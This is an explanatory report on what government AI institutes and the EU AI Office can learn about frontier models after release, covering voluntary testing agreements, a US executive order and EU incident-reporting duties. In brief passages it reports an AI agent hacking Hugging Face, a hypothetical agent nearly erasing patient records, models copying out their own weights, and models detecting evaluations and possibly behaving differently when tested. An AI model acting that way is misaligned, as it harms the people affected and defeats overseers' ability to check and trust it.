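# What government AI institutes can monitor after frontier models are deployed

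## What is there to monitor after a model is released, and which public bodies do it?

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) model means making it available to the public, to selected customers or through other companies' products. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information on how people then use the model, how it behaves and what harm it does. Governments care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test frontier models. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, observed that public bodies had mainly built ways to gather information before release and knew very little about how models were used afterwards or what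 effects that use had.

### The path of a request

A recruiter might ask a CV-screening application to rank forty applicants. The recruiter knows what the ranking is for and sees the result, but may not know which model produced it. The company behind the application receives the recruiter's account details, the request and the CVs. Its software adds its own instructions, may search the web, and sends everything to a model. The company can record all of this, including each use of an outside tool.

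The model runs on the servers of a host, which may be the developer or a cloud company. Microsoft, for instance, hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed. The host receives the bundle and generates the answer, so it can log both, along with the time and the volume of traffic. But its customer is the application company, and its records may not name the recruiter. Users and application companies often expect the host to leave their content alone, as Stein and colleagues point out, though hosts may still process it anonymously for safety checks and commercial reasons. How long each party keeps its records varies.

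A developer that does not host its own model may receive no record of how it is used. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is an American government review that drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It cites earlier research finding that developers do not know how customers use their model unless a downstream deployer, meaning a company that builds on the model, monitors that use and reports back. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. A company that develops, hosts and deploys the model itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, holds far more of the record.

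Even then, the harm to an applicant whom the software ranked last, perhaps because of a foreign-sounding name, does not show up in any log. That applicant has no account with anyone in the chain. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) therefore lists affected people as a separate party, alongside hosts, application providers and users, and one of its examples is discrimination against a job applicant.

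With an open-weight model, which anybody can download, the chain may shrink to a single organisation. If the application company rents cloud servers to run the model, a host still handles the data. If the recruiter's firm runs the model on a machine in its own office, the only log is the one the firm decides to keep. Stein and colleagues expected hosts of this sort to be small and scattered, which would make usage data hard to collect from them at scale. In 2024 they described private hosting as something people could do "in theory". It matters more now because the models people can run unobserved are only months behind closed frontier models in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, has found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them.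 Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

### Incidents, misuse and near misses

Rao and colleagues note that "AI incident" is a fairly new term without a clear definition, and each reporting law defines its scope differently. At an American government workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The second covers harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI. A break-in in July 2026 belongs in the second category. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

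Misuse occurs when a person or group uses a model to do harm. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that runs a hacking operation through several accounts at one provider. Each account may look harmless on its own, and only someone who can compare the accounts will see the operation.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose an AI agent is about to erase a hospital's patient records when a technician stops it. Nobody is hurt, so nobody complains and no newspaper reports it. The evidence is in the hospital's or the supplier's files. In October 2026 the British government was still working out how companies might identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

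Internal deployment is a developer's use of an unreleased model inside its own company. Engineers may, for example, let the model write and run code on the company's servers. No outside customers are involved who could notice if something went wrong. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in British arrangements.

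### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information governments could collect into three kinds. The table gives examples of each, with the party that usually holds the information and one of the difficulties they identify.

| Kind of information | Question | Example | Usual holder | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Who uses the model? | Volume of requests by industry or region | Model host | The figures may show competitors where the market has gaps |
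| Application usage | How do they use it? | Purpose of requests; how often the application uses tools such as a web browser | Application company | Chat logs are private, and users who agree to share them are not typical |
| Impacts and incidents | What harm follows? | Incident reports; numbers of refused requests and closed accounts | Scattered among companies, victims and outside observers | A company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it |

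In the recruiting case, integration data might show that many large employers rely on one model. Usage data would show that they use it to screen CVs, and impact data would show that applicants with certain names are disadvantaged. Each of these facts is of limited use alone. Without usage figures, an incident count gives no rate. Ten harmful episodes would be alarming in ten thousand uses, but much less so in ten billion. Usage figures without incident data show only that a product is popular. The paper therefore argues for "interconnected" monitoring, in which a government combines the three kinds of data and links the findings to a remedy. It bases this on drug safety, where the US Food and Drug Administration considers effects across the population alongside individual doctors' observations, and can then add a warning label or take a drug off the market.

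The comparison with drug regulators is weaker on privacy, however, because they do not read private conversations. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. Most of the data points in the table avoid this problem because they are totals that can be compiled without names, but totals are also the least useful data for tracing a particular misuse.

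### Why tests before release leave the question open

Monitoring after release matters more because laboratory tests cannot establish how a model will behave. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from its first year of work, the AI Security Institute described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. It thought the science was too young for such tests to certify that a system is safe.

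A test result goes out of date when the system changes. The institute named several changes that might justify a new test: an update to the model, a link to web search or other software, extra training for a specialist field, or the ability to take in longer documents. A model that passed its tests may also be able to do more months later, without any change by its developer, if a third party publishes a better framework for running agents or a new way to get around safeguards.

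New users put a released model to new purposes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on how requests are worded, the tools available and the surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their system.

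Tests before release can also miss failures simply because they are rare. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a tester has to repeat it. Suppose the tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would have about 3,000 failures daily. The bound holds only if the test requests resemble what the public will ask, which the tester does not know.

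Another difficulty is specific to AI. Rao and colleagues report that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in real use. Observing real use might remove that doubt, while more testing of the same kind would not.

### Institutes and regulators

Two kinds of public body could monitor a model after its release. An institute tests and studies advanced AI and, in most countries, cannot compel developers to do anything. A regulator can demand information or impose penalties under a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides. Sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Reporting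 is a formal, one-way notice, typically from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after the event. An institute can take part in information sharing voluntarily, but a company is obliged to report incidents only if a law requires it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and cannot compel companies to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the companies' goodwill. The Business,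 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and, as NIST (2025) announced, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Leong (2026) reported on the order on 30 September 2026 in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations,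 and mentions no power to compel. The lack of such a power was deliberate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models at an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In the United States, states, beginning with California, impose the duties to report incidents, and companies must send those reports to state authorities.

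Of the three bodies, only the European AI Office is a regulator. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, established it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and its name has not changed since. The Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

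Authority, data and capacity all limit what these bodies can learn, and lack of authority limits AISI and CAISSI most. A legal demand can only produce records that somebody has kept, and for an open-weight model on a private machine there may be no record and no known person to ask. Governments also need people who know what to ask for and can understand the reply. Stein and colleagues say the success of mandatory reporting depends on this knowledge. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models for the AI Office had 36 staff when the European powers took effect.

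## What do voluntary agreements let the American and British institutes learn?

Neither CAISI nor AISI can order a company to hand anything over, so each learns what companies agree to show it. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. At a hearing on 8 July, transcribed in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard told Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, that AISI had no statutory authority to make companies submit models before release. Narayan did not dispute this and replied that Britain could evaluate the models "as a result of capability, not statute".

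The companies have publicly agreed to share mostly access to their models. An evaluator with access enters her own requests and studies the answers. She may discover that a model can find a flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it. But even if she tests the model a year after its release, she can't learn whether a customer used it to do this last week, because the evidence is in the developer's usage logs, which record accounts, prompts, outputs and tool actions.

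### CAISSI's agreements with developers

The American institute made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes their central term: NIST would receive access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The briefing adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

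Three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reached agreements with the institute on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither statement gives the terms that changed.

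According to the May announcement, developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none at all. Commercial chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, so testing only those versions would not reveal what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public had not yet seen. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned models already in use.

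The announcement's only reference to the period after release is "post-deployment assessment", which it doesn't define. CAISI might repeat its tests after a developer updates a model, check whether the safeguards on the public version still hold, or examine how people are using the model. The published wording supports only repeat testing, since the 2024 agreements promised access to models after release, but the public part of them didn't mention records of the models' use.

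NIST's announcement says that the agreements support "information-sharing", which it connects with voluntary product improvements and with the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. It does not mention usage logs, closed accounts or notices of incidents. NIST has not published the agreements themselves, so they may contain a clause on logs or incidents. A company might also phone CAISI when something goes wrong.

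Suppose a developer with an agreement finds in its logs that a criminal group has used its model to hack several banks. Under the published terms, CAISI could test the model and estimate how much it helps with such attacks. But no published term obliges the developer to tell CAISI about the attacks, and CAISI might have no reason to run the test without knowing about them.

### Executive Order 14409

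On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government another route to unreleased models. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributed the delay to overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The final order offers the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the draft.

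The procedure is in section 3 of the order, which the government printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and these tasks measure how good a model is at advanced hacking. The departments also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
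2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
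5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They receive the model early, chiefly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can therefore skip the procedure and still release its model.

The order adds little to monitoring after release. Its 30 days end before even the trusted partners have the model, and section 3 doesn't provide for the government to examine the model again once the public is using it. The benchmarks concern hacking, so the procedure would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very useful to fraudsters. CAISI is not in charge of the procedure. The three departments consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, and the NSA decides on each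 model.

Another part of the order concerns events after release. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, also voluntary, with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The government could learn a good deal from this about which programs are open to attack, but not necessarily who had used an AI model to attack them.

The framework that puts the procedure into practice is secret. An official said on 3 August that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some of it leaked after a meeting with technology companies the next day, including an exemption for lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and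 Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

That exemption, if it is in the final text, removes early government review for some of the models that are hardest to monitor after release because anyone can run them on a private machine. CAISSI can partly make up for this by downloading and testing open-weight models without the developer's consent, but only after they are public. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

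Attempts to get the framework published have failed so far. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued federal agencies over it. A coalition from the left and the right also asked for publication. By then the large developers had seen the rules, but open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November that the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce key documents.

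The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a list of hacking tasks that the NSA considers dangerous would interest foreign governments. These reasons apply more to the benchmarks than to the rules of access. The government could state how long it keeps a model, or whether a company must report later incidents, without revealing the tests. Outsiders currently cannot check whether the framework covers anything that happens after release.

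They also cannot check the NSA's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly places a model below the threshold, that model never enters the procedure.

### The White House accord of September 2026

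Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a further set of voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. The document is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cited reports that Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

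The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. A company first adopts controls on its own models, including protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Its staff then monitor whether the controls work and review the risks. An external auditor also examines the technology, and the board of directors oversees the arrangement. Large companies already oversee their financial accounts in much the same way.

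On 3 December, the signatories and the president's AI task force set deadlines. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have control standards and board reviews in place in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). As of early December 2026, the accord has produced no audits.

An auditor could in principle learn more about deployed models than CAISSI can. If the contract allowed it, the auditor could read usage logs, compare them with the company's account of events and ask why staff had not acted on a warning. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. None of the four layers requires the findings to be sent to a government body, and the signatories have not announced any duty to publish them. An auditor could therefore describe a serious failure in detail to a company's directors without CAISSI learning of it.

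The accord also lacks penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", but notes that its enforcement remained unclear. It is hard to see how companies could do this, since OpenAI cannot read Anthropic's usage logs and Google cannot tell whether Meta's auditor found anything. A competitor will usually learn of a failure only when the public does, or when the failure damages the competitor's own systems.

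Government involvement may grow. The task force is at least following the deadlines, and The Straits Times reported that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could ask to see the audits, but under the current accord the companies could refuse.

### What Britain can see

British ministers have said little about which companies cooperate with AISI. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied in a written answer on 14 January that the government did not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave the same reply on 5 March to a question about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities. On 28 April he said that over 30 models had been tested, but did not name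 them.

Narayan was more open at the July hearing, where he said that Britain was the only country apart from the United States that could evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. When Maynard asked whether this meant all their models or only some, Narayan answered that AISI had evaluated all the core frontier models of recent generations. He did not mention xAI or Meta.

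Maynard questioned how thorough the testing was. He said AISI had been unable to verify that the safeguards on the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were effective, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period had been so short. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not been able to evaluate the models. He said its findings were in the safety cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's risks and tests, and offered the committee more detail. The two accounts are compatible, because AISI could have tested every important model but had too little time with some of them, or seen a version that differed from the one on sale.

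No statute limits what a company may refuse. It may withhold an early copy of the model, allow a few days of access when AISI wants a month, decline to supply a version without safeguards, or keep all its usage records private. AISI also cannot delay a release if it finds problems. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan told the committee, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. He said early access is useful because AISI can help companies improve their safeguards and can warn the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that they can protect important infrastructure.

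Almost everything said at the hearing about AISI's access concerned the period before release, but AISI also tests models after release. In late July it ran cyber tests on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the companies' filters against hacking requests switched off, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This access was substantial, but it was again access to models under conditions that AISI designed, not to records of what customers did.

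The best official evidence on incidents is a written answer of 27 March. An MP had asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI systems in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. Narayan described AISI's close collaboration with developers, which "enables information-sharing", its tests before release and its research on loss of control, but he did not name a mechanism for reporting incidents. This suggests that AISI has no formal reporting channel, since a minister would have had good reason to mention one. However, parliamentary answers often leave things out, and AISI may well hear of some incidents informally.

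The three voluntary arrangements do not cover the same companies. In the table, "not named" means that the official statements and news reports discussed above do not list the company. It may still have a private arrangement.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISSI | September 2026 accord | Early access for AISI, as described in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Yes |
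| Google or Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Signed | Not named |
| Microsoft | Yes | Did not sign | Not named |
| Meta | Not named | Signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Not named | Signed | Not named |
| Amazon | Not named | Did not sign | Not named |

### The argument over voluntary access

One argument for voluntary agreements is that they have already given Britain early access to models from the three companies without a law. Narayan told the committee that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had such access by statute, and he asked why Britain should replace a method that worked. He conceded that British policy can do only so much, since the companies did not incorporate in Britain or train their models there. Agreements are also quicker to change than statutes, and NIST said it had drafted its own to be flexible enough to respond rapidly as AI advances.

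Voluntary agreements may also encourage candour. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is showing the government its product at its most dangerous, and it may do so more readily if CAISI cannot fine it for the result. There is some evidence that both sides benefit. In his March answer, Narayan said that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before release. American companies have further reasons to take part. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that early cooperation could build a company's credibility with national security agencies and give it a say in who the trusted partners are.

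Much of what a developer and an institute share also needs to stay confidential. A description of how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the weaknesses, and details of a model's design are useful to competitors. Voluntary agreements can protect both kinds of information, as could a statute. Even so, the Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models become an attractive target for hackers.

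The main objection is that companies can withdraw. Narayan himself called Britain's access a "very tenuous ability", and a new chief executive or a dispute over a critical test result might end it. A British agreement with an American company also depends partly on decisions in Washington. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that on 7 July another Commons committee, on science, innovation and technology, cited American restrictions on the latest models from Anthropic and then OpenAI as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies". These restrictions affected British access in general, but Narayan's evidence on 8 July suggests that AISI had not lost its own access.

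Companies can also comply with an agreement while disclosing selectively. The developer knows which version it will release, how much time it can spare and which weaknesses its own staff have found. An institute can ask, but it has no independent record to check the answers against. The Congressional Research Service identifies similar gaps in the American order: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

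Public pressure might deter companies from refusing to cooperate, but only if the public knew which ones had refused, and the British government will not normally disclose this. When it declined to comment on Grok, the public could not tell whether xAI had cooperated fully, partly or not at all. A company can therefore give AISI nothing without damaging its reputation.

Lennett quotes two critics of the June order who disagree about whether it is truly voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its "voluntarism" a fiction and feared that officials would use the order to gain control over AI development. Thierer has a point, because the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier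 model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers that saw this happen may find it hard to decline an invitation from the NSA.

Even so, such pressure is a poor substitute for a duty to report, because officials who can push a company to act on a model they already know is dangerous still cannot ask about a misuse campaign or near miss that only the company has seen.

Developers' incentives also change after release. Before a launch, government testing gives a developer skilled evaluators who look for flaws while there is still time to fix them, and the company can cite their work in its safety card. A developer that reports an incident after launch may get no benefit and may face bad publicity, awkward questions from customers and a lawsuit. The success of voluntary testing is therefore weak evidence that companies would voluntarily report their failures. They might do so when they need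 the government's help to stop an attack, for example, or when the victim is about to go public anyway. They have the least reason to report a failure that they have fixed quietly and that nobody outside the company has noticed.

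## What must developers report under European law?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. A developer that fixes a serious failure without reporting it may therefore be breaking the law. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later.

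### Which models and which harms

Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. Capability is hard to measure, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's guidance page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission is reviewing this threshold.

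The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The AI Office would then have to read reports on many models well behind the frontier.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

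- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad, since it can cover harm a person causes by acting on a model's bad advice. But the harm must have happened, so the definition leaves out near misses, whereas California's covers some dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. If a technician stops an AI agent from erasing patient records, for example, the developer does not have to report it. The word "irreversible" may also exclude some serious harm. A developer could argue that a power cut was reversible if engineers repaired it within six hours.

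### The separate rules for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The CV-screening application that ranked job applicants would be one, so its supplier, not the developer of the underlying model, would have to report a serious incident.

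Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's guide, gives deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The European Commission (2025) excluded the duty on general-purpose models from its draft guidance on these reports. A single event can therefore require two reports, from different companies to different authorities.

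The "digital omnibus" on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed much of the high-risk regime. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the obligations in the Act's Chapter III. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it arguably began on time. A supplier would probably argue that it owes no reports on a high-risk system until the main rules for such systems apply.

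None of this postpones Article 55. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, records that they rolled back nothing already in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. For now, frontier model developers therefore have a clearer duty to report than most companies that build products on their models.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

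Article 55 does not define "undue delay" in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for companies that sign it. The Act allows developers to rely on the Code to show that they comply. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
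|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report must include the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's role. The company also states what it has done in response and what it thinks the authorities should do. Until it has resolved the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

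The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe related patterns from the company's monitoring, which may include data on near misses. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to address the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a slow repair also delays the final report.

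The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but a breach is not one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code also says that the Act's definitions take precedence over its own wording. If an intruder uses a model to enter a company's network and read its files, but damages nothing, the developer might argue that no serious incident has occurred. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open.

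The AI Office may also learn of some near misses through signatories' risk reports. Signatories must give it a report on each model's risks by the time of release, and must revise the report if a near miss seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months, including how people have used the model. The published terms of CAISI's agreements include no comparable requirement.

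### Monitoring and outside evaluators

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so the Code also requires signatories to monitor their models after release. If a signatory runs products on its own model, the monitoring must cover the model's behaviour in those products. The Code lists eleven possible methods, including collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy.

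Signatories must take this list into account but need not adopt any particular method. One company could analyse its logs every day while another relied mostly on complaints, and both might claim to comply. Signatories must also review outside sources, such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, to find serious incidents. They must tell users and downstream companies where to report incidents, but the Code cannot oblige those users and companies to report them.

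Before releasing a new model, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Where available, they also receive the model's chains of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem.

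The evaluators can publish what they find. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Their findings therefore depend less than AISI's on a company's or minister's willingness to disclose them. But the evaluators, like AISI, do not see customers' records.

### Signatories and other developers

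Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code, while Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, cited legal uncertainties and said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". By August 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral had also signed, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

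Although Meta refused to sign the Code, Article 55 of the EU AI Act still requires it to track and report serious incidents if it supplies a model with systemic risk. A company that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta could, for instance, set its own reporting deadlines and explain why they are prompt enough.

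This gives a non-signatory more freedom but less certainty. The Commission can check whether OpenAI reported a death within ten days, but if Meta took twenty, the Commission would first have to show that twenty days was an undue delay. Meta can't be sure in advance that the Commission will accept its system.

### The powers of the AI Office

The AI Office does not have to wait for a report. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists four powers that became enforceable on 2 August 2026. They run roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

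1. **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This could include records of incidents or of how the company monitors misuse.
2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software uses to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including the source code.
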